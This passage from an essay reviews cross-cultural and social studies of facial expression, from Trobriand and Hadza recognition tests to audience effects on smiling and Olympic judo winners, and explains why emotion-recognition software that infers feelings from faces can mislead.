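The researchers then asked 36 more Trobriand adolescents which face a girl would make while saying something. For "back off or I will attack you", 69% chose the gasping face and 6% the scowl. For "don't hurt me, I don't want to fight", answers were spread across all six faces, and only 11% chose the gasping face. These results do not support the behavioural ecology view, which had predicted a scowl for the threat and a gasp for submission. The wrinkled nose fit the view better, since 56% matched it to "that stinks" and only 22% to the word for disgust.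 The smile fit less well, since everyone matched it to happiness but only 67% to a friendly greeting.

Because nobody had predicted the result for the gasping face, Crivelli and colleagues ran a new experiment to check it. They showed four photographs of a man to 58 Trobrianders and 58 Spaniards, all aged 13 to 17, and asked them to touch the one in which he wanted to start a fight and attack others. Among the Trobrianders, 78% chose the gasping face and 16% the scowl, with nearly identical results on two distant islands. The Spaniards most often chose the scowl. The odds of choosing the gasping face were about 49 times higher for a Trobriander than for a Spaniard, which implies that roughly 7% of the Spaniards chose it.

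Only 47% of the Spaniards chose the scowl. Most of the others must have picked the wrinkled nose or the neutral face. Younger children at the same Madrid school had matched a scowl to the word "anger" 91% of the time. The photographs and ages differed, but people who agree that a face looks angry may not agree on what the person is about to do. Discover's *Are Facial Expressions Universal* reports that the Spaniards thought the gasping man would run away scared, but the experiment didn't ask them that.

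Of the Mwani children, 53% chose the gasping face for fear, which is evidence against the idea that people in small-scale societies generally see it as a threat. But 41% of the children who watched the videos chose it for anger, more than chose any other face.

### Asking the Hadza in their own words

Accounts of how facial expressions evolved are often set among hunter-gatherers on the African savannah. In *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues (2020) tested the Hadza of northern Tanzania, who still ate mostly wild food during the study in 2016. The Hadza live in small camps in the kind of landscape these accounts describe, though Gendron and colleagues stress that they are a modern people, not a relic of the Stone Age.

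In one study, 43 Hadza and 45 Americans said in their own words what the people in six photographs were feeling. The Hadza used the expected emotion word 24% of the time and the Americans 73%.

| Face | Expected word | Hadza, % | Americans, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scowl | anger | 67 | 69 |
| Smile | happiness | 44 | 78 |
| Wide eyes | surprise | 15 | 76 |
| Pout | sadness | 12 | 76 |
| Gasp | fear | 7 | 67 |
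| Wrinkled nose | disgust | 0 | 69 |

The scowl result is the best evidence in any of these studies that people in different cultures read an unpleasant face the same way, because participants weren't given a list of words to choose from. But the Hadza also used their word for anger, *ofa-*, for pouts, gasps and wrinkled noses. Three times as many Hadza called the gasping face angry as called it afraid. Only 28 of the roughly 61 uses of *ofa-* (46%) were for the scowl, compared with about 31 of 32 uses of the Americans' word for anger. Gendron and colleagues found only 21 clear terms for mental states in a Hadza dictionary, so one word may have to cover several feelings.

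Like the Himba, the Hadza often described actions when asked about feelings. About half of their answers did so, compared with 6% of the Americans'. For the pout, 42% of the Hadza said the person was crying.

The other study returned to a method close to Ekman's. Fifty-four Hadza heard short stories that included an emotion word, and chose between two faces after each. When one face was pleasant and the other unpleasant, they chose the predicted face nearly 80% of the time. When the two were equally unpleasant and equally aroused, this fell to 64%, compared with 87% for Americans. In these pairs, the Hadza chose the gasping face for fear 72% of the time, the scowl for anger 61% and the wrinkled nose for disgust 59%, which was not clearly better than chance. With the same correction for guessing as before, about 44% knew the answer for fear and 22% for anger.

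Some Hadza had been to school, where they learned Swahili and met people from other groups. Among those with no schooling and little Swahili, the estimates were 65% for fear, 58% for anger and 60% for disgust, and only the estimate for fear was still clearly above chance. The gap between 7% and 72% for the gasping face shows how much the results depend on the task. People may recognise fear in a face when a story suggests it, but not think of it unprompted. They may also choose the wide-eyed face because the person in the story has something to look at.

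### How much agreement is left

In all of this fieldwork, participants matched smiles to the predicted emotion more often than most other faces, and supporters of universal expressions can fairly count that as evidence for their view. But as in the Fore studies, the smile was the only clearly pleasant face shown, so participants could usually identify it just by telling pleasant from unpleasant.

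The same problem affects the unpleasant emotions. Someone who could tell only pleasant from unpleasant would have to guess among four unpleasant faces and would be right 25% of the time. Averaged over sadness, fear, disgust and anger, the Trobriand children scored 27%, the Trobriand adolescents 30%, the Mwani 34% and the Spaniards 91%. The Trobrianders' scores for sadness and the Mwani's scores for fear were well above 25%, so pleasantness does not explain everything. How agitated a face looks could explain some of the rest. Crivelli and colleagues found that pleasantness and agitation together accounted for nearly all of the pattern in the Trobriand children's choices.

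Researchers dispute whether this explanation covers earlier findings. The psychologist Disa Sauter, with Ekman and others, had found that Himba listeners could match cries and laughs to emotion stories better than chance. Gendron (2015) says her team's experiments show that the Himba heard only whether a sound was positive or negative. Sauter's group reanalysed its data and concluded that hearing that difference could not explain the result.

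Suttie (2017) reports that Sauter also worries that the Trobriand findings are inconsistent, and the results do differ between children and adolescents. The children chose the gasping face about equally often for anger, fear and disgust, while the adolescents clearly favoured anger. The scores for smiles differ even more, at 58% for the children and 100% for the adolescents. Crivelli and colleagues suggested that the children scored lower than people in earlier studies because they could also choose a neutral face, but the adolescents had that option too. The difference might be due to age or to the practice round with animal pictures that the adolescents completed.

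The psychologist Jessica Tracy told Suttie that so many studies have produced results like Ekman's that something about emotional expression must be universal. In her own work in Burkina Faso, which Crivelli and colleagues summarise, people chose the expected answer 47.5% of the time, when guessing would have given 12.5%. The rate ranged from 30% for fear to 84% for happiness. These results fit newer versions of basic emotion theory, which expect cultural dialects, but not the older idea that people everywhere read the faces alike.

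Another objection is that the photographs of "gasping" faces do not show a gasp. Kret and Straffon (2018) raise it in *Reply to Crivelli et al*, though they broadly agree with the conclusion. In a real gasp, as in *The Scream*, the mouth hangs open and mostly hides the teeth. Crivelli's photographs show stretched lips and exposed teeth, which is closer to the bared-teeth face of other primates. Kret and Straffon point to similar faces on Greek Gorgons, Egyptian statues of the god Bes and medieval gargoyles, all meant to frighten. These examples make the Trobrianders' choice look less exotic, but they do not show how common it is to read such faces as threatening, because anyone looking for threatening teeth in art will easily find them.

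The samples are small on both sides of the argument. Each Trobriand child in the one-word test heard a single word, so the figure for each emotion comes from 13 to 15 children. The Mwani's 53% for fear is 19 children out of 36, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 68%. But small samples cannot explain a gap as wide as the one for the scowl, 7% against 91%.

Translation could also explain some of the results. Gendron and colleagues suspect that some of the Himba emotion words are recent borrowings, which would explain why the Himba seldom used them and why hearing them had so little effect. People in some small-scale societies also consider it impossible to know what is in another person's mind, so their descriptions of behaviour may partly reflect what they think they can properly say about a stranger. The fight experiment largely avoids these difficulties because the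 researchers named no emotion and asked only who was about to attack.

### What a classifier would learn

A classifier learns how a particular group of people labels faces. The children's choices give a rough idea of what would happen if a developer trained one in Madrid and used it in the Trobriands. If all five emotion words come up equally often, the word is "fear" in .93 / (.93 + .15), or 86%, of the cases where a Spanish child points to the gasping face. The .15 comes from children who chose that face for disgust. For Trobriand children, the figure is .31 / (.08 + .04 + .30 + .31 + .29), or 30%. A well-calibrated classifier trained on the Spanish answers would therefore score the gasping face at 86% for fear, but Trobriand children would agree with that label only 30% of the time. Users could not detect this disagreement from the score, because the software computes it from the picture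 and its training labels.

Training the software on labels from Trobrianders would make it better at predicting how Trobrianders label faces. For the Himba or the Hadza, the developer would also have to change the list of possible labels. A system with eight emotion labels cannot return "crying" or "looking at something", although many participants gave such answers. These descriptions are closer to what the face is doing, which a coder can check. Even within one culture, a single label may cover different expressions. Kret and Straffon found both open-mouthed gasps and bared teeth among the "fear" pictures in standard research collections.

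Even with local labels, the developer would still not know what anyone feels. All of these experiments measured perceived emotion, and the people in the photographs were posing. When a Spanish child calls the gasping face afraid and a Trobriander says the man wants to fight, there is no felt emotion to check either answer against. The Spanish child's answer counts as correct only because it matches the label on the photograph.

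The experiments also do not show how Himba, Trobriand, Mwani or Hadza people move their own faces. Crivelli and colleagues note that Trobrianders may have other expressions for anger or fear that are missing from the standard photographs. Observers have reported wide-eyed, gasping threats during confrontations in several small-scale societies, and Maori performers make a similar face, with the tongue out, in the haka. Those reports suggest that some people gasp when they threaten someone, but a haka is a performance, and Crivelli and colleagues give no figures for how often people gasp when they are angry.

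The Fore people Ekman videotaped were also posing, and spontaneous expressions are harder to study. *A Multidisciplinary Approach to Research in Small-Scale Societies* recommends that researchers live with a community for a long time, partly to see how people behave naturally in many situations.

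## Watching films alone, with friends and with strangers

When Mead objected that Ekman had tested only posed faces, he could point to a study that he and Friesen had reported in 1972. They used a hidden camera to film male university students in Tokyo and California as they watched a neutral travelogue and distressing films of surgery and accidents. Ekman writes that they picked Japan because of the popular notion that its people are inscrutable. He and Friesen hoped to show that Japanese students react like Americans when alone but hide their distress in front of someone in authority.

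### The hidden camera

In the first analysis, Japanese and American observers watched the recordings and guessed whether each student had watched a distressing film or the travelogue. Observers in the two countries gave nearly the same answers, whichever country the student came from. Ekman saw that this agreement did not prove that Japanese and American students had made the same expressions. If every Japanese student had looked disgusted and every American sad, observers could still have told the surgery film from the travelogue.

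The researchers therefore had the facial movements themselves coded by people who did not know which film was playing. According to Matsumoto's *Culture and Emotional Expression*, the coders used a forerunner of FACS to score the last three minutes of the travelogue and all three minutes of the final distressing clip. The movements were then combined into expressions of the six emotions, of which disgust, sadness, anger and surprise were the most common. The correlation between the two countries was .72 for the eyes and lids, .92 for the brows and forehead, and .88 for expressions of the whole face.

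These correlations compare how often each group made each expression, so an expression common among the Americans was usually common among the Japanese too. They don't show how expressive the students were (about a fifth in each country didn't move their faces at all) or whether their expressions matched what they felt.

Later in the experiment, a scientist in a white coat sat with each student during a distressing film. *American-Japanese Cultural Difference in Intensity Ratings* (1989) adds that the scientist had high status and came from the student's own culture. The Japanese students now showed more positive and fewer negative expressions than the Americans.

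### Display rules

Ekman and Friesen explained the difference with display rules, which are learned and which Ekman regards as specific to each culture. In his theory, an inborn "facial affect program" stores a typical expression for each emotion, and display rules modify it before it reaches the face. On this account, no rule applied when the students were alone, so their faces showed what they felt. With the scientist in the room, the Japanese students smiled because they were following a rule against showing distress to an authority.

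Display rules are easy to recognise in ordinary life. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Cultural Display Rules* gives the American examples of telling boys not to cry and laughing at a boss's unfunny jokes. The film study became the standard evidence that such rules modify universal facial expressions, and textbooks still present it that way.

### The condition that went missing

Alan Fridlund, who had written about facial expression with Ekman before he broke with basic emotion theory, objected that the usual account of the study leaves out part of it. Matsumoto, for example, describes two conditions, one in which students watched alone and one with an experimenter present. The study had three, and the two sides disagree about the order of the last two. Crivelli and Fridlund, in *Inside-Out* (2019), rely on Friesen's unpublished dissertation.

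| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crivelli and Fridlund's account | Watching alone | Watching with the experimenter | Interview while the films played again |
| Ekman's account | Watching alone | Interview | Watching with the interviewer |
| Japanese and American faces | Similar | Similar | Different |

If Crivelli and Fridlund are right, sitting with an authority did not make the Japanese students hide anything, and the prediction failed its first test. Ekman replies that the interview was never meant to be upsetting, so the students had little to hide until the films started again. Crivelli and Fridlund also write that Ekman disclosed the extra condition only in 2017, but he had discussed it in his 1999 chapter. On either account, the two groups looked alike in one kind of company but not in another, so what the other person is doing matters as well as whether anyone is there.

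Fridlund's other main objection was that nobody knows whether the two groups felt the same. The students reported their feelings afterwards, but the researchers never analysed the answers. Ekman's explanation is that students who hide distress from an authority would also play it down on that authority's questionnaire. He relied instead on earlier research by Richard Lazarus, in which the same films had produced the same physiological response in Japanese and Americans. That suggests the films were about equally stressful for both groups, but it can't show that both felt disgust rather than fear, because, as Siegel and colleagues found, bodily changes don't reliably distinguish one emotion from another.

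The scientist may also have changed what the students felt. Crivelli and Fridlund point out that Japanese and American students probably differ in their attitudes to authority and to being research participants. A student who smiles at a professor during a surgery film could be masking disgust or could by then feel more embarrassed than disgusted.

### Smiling at a friend in another room

Fridlund (1991), in *Sociality of Solitary Smiling*, showed 64 students a 13-minute tape and asked them how they felt. The tape showed babies, a dog playing with a flower, sea otters and a Steve Martin comedy sketch. Electrodes on both cheeks measured the activity of the zygomaticus major, the main smiling muscle. To keep the students from thinking about their faces, he added dummy electrodes and told them that he was recording brain waves, heart rate and sweating.

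Eight men and eight women took part in each of four conditions. Students in the first condition came alone and watched alone. The rest each brought a friend of the same sex, and a coin toss decided which of the two Fridlund would measure. In the second condition, the student watched alone and believed the friend was down the hall taking psychological tests. In the third, the student watched alone but believed the friend was watching the same tape in another room. Both stories were false, and the friend could follow the experiment from the control room. In the fourth, the friends sat side by side and were told not to talk or look at each other.

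Afterwards, the students marked on a line from 0 to 100 how happy they had felt during the tape. The muscle readings below are typical values in microvolts, converted back from the logarithms that Fridlund reports.

| Condition | Left cheek | Right cheek | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 15 | 20 | 58 |
| Alone, friend taking tests | 18 | 20 | 61 |
| Alone, friend watching elsewhere | 27 | 26 | 54 |
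| Friend in the room | 27 | 27 | 65 |

Students who watched alone but thought a friend was watching elsewhere smiled about as much as those with a friend beside them. They gave the lowest happiness ratings of any group, though the differences were small enough to be chance. Activity in a muscle that lowers the brow did not follow the same pattern as smiling, so the students were not simply tensing their faces more.

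Fridlund concludes that smiling increased with how social the situation was, but the numbers look more like a single jump, from a friend who was busy to a friend who was watching the same tape. He acknowledges that the smaller step from no friend to a busy friend could be due to chance. His test statistics imply that the viewing condition accounted for about 16% of the variation in smiling. Reported happiness accounted for about 5%, which was not statistically significant. Most of the variation between students was therefore unrelated to either.

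Fridlund also described the experiment to 24 undergraduates and five graduate students who were studying faces and emotion, and asked them to predict the results. Both groups thought that happiness and smiling would rise together across the conditions. The graduate students expected the correlation between smiling and happiness to be strongest (.94) among people who came alone, and expected no correlation among those sitting with a friend. In the real data, the correlation was weak in every condition and, if anything, strongest among those sitting with a friend.

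### How much feeling still matters

Smiles may still be related to feeling. Everyone saw the same tape and reported about the same happiness, so the experiment had little chance of showing what a change in happiness would do. People also use a 0-to-100 line differently, which weakens any correlation across individuals. Fridlund himself writes that his results do not exclude a role for emotion.

Studies that compare the same person's reactions to different jokes avoid the problem with the rating line. Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann (2013), in *Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression*, reviewed seven such studies and found average correlations of .56 to .73 between amusement and smiling or laughter. The correlations were much lower for other kinds of happiness.

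Some of the link may come from what people are looking at. Fridlund cites a 1979 dissertation in which people watching alone reported being equally happy during films of a monkey, a dog and the ocean, but smiled a good deal at the animals and hardly at all at the ocean. The published report of that research left out the ocean film. In Fridlund, Sabini and colleagues' *Audience effects on solitary faces during imagery* (1990), people who only imagined enjoying themselves smiled more when the imagined scene was more social.

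A fairer comparison of how feeling and company affect expression has to vary both. *The Intensity of Facial Expression is Determined by Underlying Affective State and Social Situation* (Hess, Banse and Kappas, 1995) varied how strong the material was, how social the viewing was, and whether the other person was a friend or a stranger. Feeling and company both affected how strongly people expressed themselves. Jakobs, Manstead and Fischer also varied the strength of the film and the relationship between viewers, and found that both affected expression. Summarising this and related work, Crivelli and Fridlund write that friends can increase expression and strangers can reduce it. A blank face during a comedy is therefore weaker evidence of boredom when someone is watching with a stranger than with a friend.

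Differences in power may also weaken the link between feeling and expression. Hecht and LaFrance (1998) found that people with as much power as their partner, or more, smiled more when they felt more positive, while people with less power did not. They described this as the difference between a licence and an obligation to smile. The finding may not hold everywhere. Reisenzein and colleagues list a 2003 experiment by Hall and Horgan in which happiness and happy expressions correlated at .38 among people in a low-power role, about as high as in many studies where power played no part.

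Basic emotion theorists now accept much of this. In *Debate* (Keltner, Cordaro and colleagues, 2015), Keltner and Cordaro agree with Fridlund that the relationship between two people affects both the expression and what others infer from it. They mention power, how well the people know each other, and whether they are cooperating or competing. For instance, they would not expect a show of embarrassment by someone of high status to signal submission.

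### Is there a true expression underneath?

Display rules and the behavioural ecology view both predict that people's facial expressions change when others are present. If display rules are right, people alter their expressions of emotion to suit the company, so a face should be most informative about emotion when the person is alone. On the behavioural ecology view, there is no original expression to alter, and a person smiling alone is addressing someone they imagine.

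The weak link between smiling and happiness among Fridlund's solitary students counts against display rules. But Reisenzein and colleagues report a 2002 study by Lee and Wagner in which the correlation was slightly higher when people were alone (.42) than in company (.31), as display rules predict. Reisenzein and colleagues conclude that holding back expressions cannot explain why so many emotions occur without the predicted face.

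Display rules have more trouble explaining babies' smiles. Jones, Collins and Hong (1991), in *An Audience Effect on Smile Production in 10-Month-Old Infants*, found that infants' smiles depended on whether they had an audience, apparently without any difference in emotion. Ten months is very early to have learned a cultural norm about smiling. A defender of display rules could answer that babies are born with some tendency to smile at people and learn the rules later, but that would mean an audience can change a smile without any rule.

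Ekman changed his position in 1997, when he expected that some people follow display rules even when alone, out of habit or because they imagine how others would react. This fits Fridlund's results but undermines the film study, because nobody can be sure that the students who were alone in Tokyo and California showed unaltered expressions. Crivelli and Fridlund call display rules an "escape clause" because a researcher can invoke them whenever the predicted face fails to appear. They add that no one can observe the expression before a rule alters it.

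Supporters of the behavioural ecology view can also explain away apparent counterevidence. The students who came alone and watched alone still smiled more during the tape than before it. Fridlund suggests that they may have been thinking of an absent friend or of the experimenter. He concedes that an imagined audience can never be ruled out completely, but argues that the theory is still testable because researchers can make a situation more or less social and see whether smiling changes with it. That is reasonable, but such experiments test whether company affects smiling, which the other side also accepts.

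Under either theory, emotion recognition software would need information about the social setting. If the display rules account is right, the software would have to identify the rule the person was following and correct for its effect, which depends on who is present and how they are related. If the behavioural ecology view is right, there is no such effect to correct for, but the software would still need information about whom the smile was for. The emotion module in Hu and colleagues' toolkit receives no information about anyone except the person whose face it is processing.

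Software might be able to tell a felt smile from a managed one by its appearance. Ekman holds that in a smile of real enjoyment, called a Duchenne smile, the muscle around the eye also contracts (action unit 6), while other smiles involve only the lips. A camera could detect this without information about who else is there. But Crivelli and Fridlund report later findings that people can easily fake the Duchenne smile and that intense unpleasant stimulation also produces it. They think the eye muscle reflects the strength of a reaction, whether or not it is pleasant.

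### One smile, three audiences

Suppose a shop assistant gives exactly the same smile, with action units 6 and 12, to a friend, the manager and a customer. The software returns "happy, 95%" each time. All three results may correctly predict what observers would call the face.

According to the display rules account, the assistant may be showing unaltered pleasure to the friend, exaggerating it for the manager and hiding irritation from the customer. According to behavioural ecology, the smile invites the friend to stay and chat, assures the manager of cooperation and makes the customer welcome. The assistant could be happy or unhappy in any of these cases.

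This example uses invented numbers to show how much the audience can matter. Suppose the assistant is happy 30% of the time, whoever is there, and smiles at the rates below. The last column is calculated from these numbers using Bayes' rule.

| Audience | Smiles when happy | Smiles when not happy | Chance that the smiling assistant is happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| Manager | 90% | 50% | 44% |
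| Customer | 95% | 95% | 30% |

For the friend, the calculation is (.80 × .30) / (.80 × .30 + .20 × .70) = .63. For the customer, the smile provides no information, so the probability that the assistant is happy stays at 30%. If the three kinds of encounter are equally common, the best estimate from the smile alone is 41%, which is much too low for the friend and too high for the customer. A better camera would not improve this estimate, because the three smiles are identical.

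Information about who is present would help the software only if someone also knew how often this assistant smiles at each person when happy and when not. To find that out, an employer would have to ask the assistant about their feelings many times, and an assistant who smiles for the manager's benefit may also claim to be happy when they are not.

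## Smiles of bowlers, Olympic medallists and judo winners

Unlike employers, researchers who study sport have a good reason, independent of facial expression, to think that a particular person is happy at a particular moment. A judo fighter who has just won an Olympic medal is almost certainly pleased, and a camera can record the fighter's face within seconds. If happiness makes people smile, the recording should show a smile.

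### Bowlers and their friends

When bowlers see how many pins they have knocked down, their backs are to their companions. A moment later they turn to face them. The result, good or bad, is the same before and after the turn.

In *Social and emotional messages of smiling*, Kraut and Johnston (1979) observed bowlers to separate the effect of a good roll from the effect of company. Over 1,793 balls, bowlers often smiled while looking at or talking to other people, but not necessarily after knocking down all the pins. In a second study, of 166 balls, they rarely smiled while facing the pins but often did while facing their friends. The researchers also observed ice hockey fans and pedestrians. Ruiz-Belda and colleagues repeated the bowling study in 2003 and added football fans whose team had just scored. The table gives the rates as summarised in *Are smiles a sign of happiness?* (Crivelli,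 Carrera and Fernández-Dols, 2014).

| People observed | Smiling while interacting, % | Smiling otherwise, % |
|---|---|---|
| Bowlers, 1979 | 42 | 4 |
| Ice hockey fans, 1979 | 27 | 12 |
| Pedestrians, 1979 | 62 | 12 |
| Bowlers after a strike, 2003 | 78 | 9 |
| Football fans after a goal, 2003 | 70 | 7 |

Senator William Proxmire gave the 1979 study's funder a Golden Fleece Award, his prize for wasting public money. In *Why Bowlers Smile*, Kraut replies that the study was serious research on evolution. Other primates bare their teeth at members of their own species to signal appeasement and friendliness, and human smiles seemed to work in a similar way.

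Feeling did have some effect on smiling. The hockey fans also smiled after events that favoured their team, but it is harder to tell from the totals whether they were talking to anyone at the time. Pedestrians were only slightly more likely to smile in good weather, but good weather is unlikely to cause strong emotion.

The bowling result has its own weaknesses. If a smile takes a second or two to form, bowlers will often smile after turning round, even if their friends have no effect. A strike in the middle of a game is also a fairly small pleasure.

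### Smiling with the eyes

Basic emotion theorists link happiness to a particular kind of smile, the Duchenne smile, which involves the muscle around the eye (action unit 6) as well as the mouth (action unit 12). It is named after Duchenne de Boulogne, a French neurologist who studied facial muscles by stimulating them with electricity. In his 1862 book, quoted by the Association for Psychological Science, he wrote that people can move the mouth muscle at will but that only the "sweet emotions of the soul" contract the muscle around the eye. He thought that a smile without this contraction revealed a false friend.

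People can raise the corners of the mouth just to be polite, so a smile with the mouth alone may not reflect enjoyment. Duchenne argued that nobody can contract the eye muscle at will, so a smile that includes it must come from real enjoyment. This reasoning fails if, as Crivelli and Fridlund report, people can easily fake a Duchenne smile. Even if Duchenne had been right, his rule would only help to interpret a smile that is already there. It couldn't be used to work out how often happy people smile, which is what the sports studies measured.

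### On the podium

Fernández-Dols and Ruiz-Belda studied gold medallists during the awards ceremonies at the 1992 Olympic Games, when their pleasure should have been far greater than a bowler's. Crivelli and colleagues report that the medallists smiled 10% of the time while waiting behind the podium, up to 76% while interacting with the officials who presented their medals or with the crowd, and 3% while standing for the national anthem.

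Some of the medallists later recalled feeling about equally happy in the stages with and without interaction, even though their smiles came and went. The two stages without interaction lasted 18 and 22.6 seconds on average, which is plenty of time for a smile to form, so the objection to the bowling study doesn't apply here.

Display rules could explain why the medallists smiled so little during the anthem, because many people think it calls for a solemn face. They explain the lack of smiling during the wait behind the podium less well, since no obvious norm forbids a new Olympic champion to smile there. The reports of happiness are also weaker evidence than they seem, because athletes who remember the whole ceremony as one very happy event may not be able to say afterwards whether they were a little happier when they received the medal.

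### Olympic judo in photographs

The best evidence on the other side comes from the judo competition at the 2004 Athens Olympics. In *The Thrill of Victory and the Agony of Defeat*, Matsumoto and Willingham (2006) examined photographs of medal winners at the end of the match and at two points in the medal ceremony. The full sample of 84 athletes from 35 countries included fifth-place finishers. The camera took eight pictures a second, according to the World Economic Forum's *This is what the Olympics tell us about human emotion* (2016).

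Matsumoto reports that six athletes had no usable pictures from the end of the match. Of the other 78, 67 showed at least one expression that FACS coders could score, and 33 of those showed two or more. The researchers then looked up all 118 expressions in EMFACS, a dictionary that assigns emotions to combinations of action units, and found an emotion for all but four. This step is close to what a classifier does. It shows that the faces fit configurations on the theory's list, but the evidence for what the athletes felt comes from the result of the match.

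That evidence is good, because the faces of winners and losers differed sharply. Crivelli and colleagues counted from the published results that 29 of 40 winners showed a Duchenne smile. Among the 42 athletes who lost, only one smiled at all. The rest showed sadness, contempt, disgust, fear or no emotion. All but one of the athletes who smiled had therefore just won, so someone who saw only a smile could have picked out a winner with very few mistakes. Supporters of the behavioural ecology view have to explain why the losers hardly smiled in front of the same crowd. They can argue that a person who has just lost has little reason to invite others to celebrate, but basic emotion theory predicts the difference more directly.

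None of the silver medallists smiled when they lost their finals. At the medal ceremony, which began about half an hour after the last match of the day, 54 of the 56 medallists smiled as they received their medals. Silver medallists made up a quarter of the group and about a quarter of those smiling, so a smile was no longer a useful clue to whether an athlete had won or lost their last match.

Matsumoto attributes the change to the ceremony, where athletes meet dignitaries and face a television audience. He also found that gold and bronze medallists, who had all won their last match, were more likely to show Duchenne smiles without signs of control. Silver medallists more often showed smiles without the eye muscle, smiles mixed with sadness, or "controlled" Duchenne smiles, in which the corners of the mouth tighten as if the person were biting a lip. Matsumoto thinks the silver medallists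 were either masking unhappiness or feeling mixed emotions, but the photographs can't show which. If they were masking, the eye muscle was part of a managed smile and Duchenne's test failed, whereas if their feelings were mixed, the smile may have been partly sincere.

### Countries, and athletes who cannot see

Matsumoto found no significant cultural differences in the expressions at the end of the match or at the ceremony. But the 84 athletes came from 35 countries, an average of fewer than three per country, so the researchers compared only three groups: North America and Western Europe, East Asia, and everyone else. *Children's Nonverbal Displays of Winning and Losing* calls this grouping arguably arbitrary. It also reports that, in a quiet stage of the ceremony in the same study, winners from the first two groups tended to show Duchenne smiles, while winners from the third tended to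 smile without using the eye muscle. This difference is hard to reconcile with Matsumoto's summary. The general finding has wider support, though. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a 2026 review, found that spontaneous expressions of happiness, sadness and fear were largely consistent across cultures but differed in strength and frequency.

Matsumoto and Willingham also repeated the research with blind judo fighters, some of them blind from birth, who made much the same faces after winning and losing as sighted athletes. Someone who has never seen a face cannot have copied a smile, so this is strong evidence that people don't need to learn smiling by watching. The finding doesn't show whether the winners smiled because they were happy or because they had an audience, since blind athletes can hear the crowd.

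### Judo winners on video

Crivelli, who also led the Trobriand experiments, and his colleagues tested Matsumoto and Willingham's conclusion in the same sport, judo. At the 2010 Spanish under-23 championship, they filmed 55 winners for the first seven seconds after each match ended. Two FACS coders coded the recordings frame by frame, at 25 frames a second. Others noted whether the winner was interacting with the audience. This counted only if the winner faced the audience and made a communicative gesture with the arms or hands, such as a greeting, pointing or a sign of triumph.

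For the second study, Crivelli and colleagues used commercial DVDs of international competitions. They coded the first five seconds after 119 instant wins, the judo equivalent of a knockout, by fighters from 29 countries. An instant win comes without warning, so the winners could not have started celebrating while the clock ran down.

| | Spanish championship | International competitions |
|---|---|---|
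| Winners showing any smile | 13 of 55 (24%) | 41 of 119 (34%) |
| Winners showing a Duchenne smile | 8 of 55 (15%) | 25 of 119 (21%) |
| Duchenne smiles among winners interacting with the audience | 8 of 32 (25%) | 23 of 79 (29%) |
| Duchenne smiles among the other winners | 0 of 23 | 2 of 40 (5%) |

All but two of the 33 Duchenne smiles came from winners who were interacting with the audience, but most winners who interacted did not show one. The link with interaction was weaker for smiles of any kind. Crivelli and colleagues write that virtually all smiles were interactive, but by their figures 8 of the 54 winners who smiled were not interacting.

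Most winners opened their mouths and lowered their heads. The open mouths might come from exhaustion, and the lowered heads from the judo fighters' habit of straightening their uniforms before the referee formally announces the result.

### Does happiness drop out?

Crivelli and colleagues conclude that social interaction predicted Duchenne smiles and that happiness did not. Their claim about social interaction is well supported and fits the laboratory findings on audiences, but their claim about happiness is stronger than the data justify.

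Only 20 of the Spanish medal winners reported their feelings, between two and thirty minutes after their matches. On a scale from 0 to 7, those who had shown a Duchenne smile rated their happiness at 6.3 on average, and those who had not rated it at 5.3. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance, but the true difference could also be nearly three points. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the link between Duchenne smiles and reported happiness was .39, about as strong as the link between Duchenne smiles and interaction in the full Spanish sample (.35). Only the second link, which was measured in almost three times as many fighters, was statistically significant.

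The international study used winning a gold or bronze medal as a proxy for happiness because it had no reports of how the winners felt. Medal winners should be happier than people who have only won a preliminary round. Duchenne smiles followed 17 of 52 medal wins and 8 of 67 preliminary wins. In a statistical model with both predictors, social interaction multiplied the odds of a Duchenne smile by about 6 (plausible range 1.3 to 27.6), and a medal multiplied them by about 2.6 (just under 1 to 6.8). The medal effect narrowly missed statistical significance, and the two ranges overlap so much that it is uncertain which predictor is stronger.

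Crivelli and colleagues suggest that medals may matter because finals draw bigger and more enthusiastic crowds. But happiness may also increase the interaction they measured, because their definition includes signs of triumph. If a happier winner is more likely to raise a fist to the stands, part of the effect of happiness will appear in the model as an effect of interaction.

### The moment the coders chose

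In the photographs, 73% of winners showed a Duchenne smile, compared with 19% of the 174 winners on video. By Haidt and Keltner's thresholds, 73% is strong support for the predicted configuration and 19% is too low to count as weak support. The video figure rises to 31% if we count only gold and bronze medal wins, so higher stakes don't explain the whole gap.

How researchers sample time could account for much of the rest. Suppose a winner gasps for breath for two seconds, smiles at the crowd for one second and then looks down for four. A researcher who codes all seven seconds will record a smile, while one who codes only the first movement will record an open mouth. A photograph taken at a random moment has a one in seven chance of catching the smile, but an editor who picks the most expressive picture will probably choose one that shows it.

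Matsumoto and Willingham coded 190 of 2,735 photographs, and Crivelli and colleagues object that the sample was unsystematic. If clear, lively faces were more likely to be selected, the sample would contain too many smiles. Crivelli and colleagues also doubt that coders can reliably separate Duchenne smiles from others in still pictures. The videos could undercount smiles, because a winner who first smiled after ten seconds, on reaching the coach, would count as not smiling.

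Matsumoto and Willingham argued that the crowd probably did not affect the expressions they analysed, which were the very first at the end of the match, and that athletes manage their faces later. *Female athletes explicitly gesture in emotional situations* likewise summarises the judo research as showing that athletes share an immediate reaction and then modify it according to display rules and culture. But in the videos, the first movement of any kind came about two seconds after the match ended, and the average Duchenne smile after about two and a half. By then a fighter has had time to look up at the stands. The photographs don't include a separate measure of who was interacting with whom, so they can't show that the first smiles were independent of the audience.

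### What a smile detector would have reported

A smile detector that worked perfectly would have reported the following.

| Athlete and moment | Share smiling | Evidence about the feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Gold medallist with officials or the crowd | up to 76% of the time | Reported happiness about the same throughout |
| Gold medallist waiting behind the podium | 10% of the time | Reported happiness about the same throughout |
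| Gold medallist during the anthem | 3% of the time | Reported happiness about the same throughout |
| Judo silver medallist at the end of the final | none | Had just lost |
| Judo silver medallist receiving the medal | nearly all | Had lost the final earlier |
| Judo winner interacting with the audience, on video | 46 of 111 (41%) | Had just won |
| Other judo winners on video | 8 of 63 (13%) | Had just won |

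Each of these outputs would be correct as a description of movement, but errors arise when someone relabels "smiling" as "happy". If all 174 judo winners on video were happy to have won, the detector would then miss 120 of them. If it also required the eye muscle to contract, to exclude polite smiles, it would miss 141.

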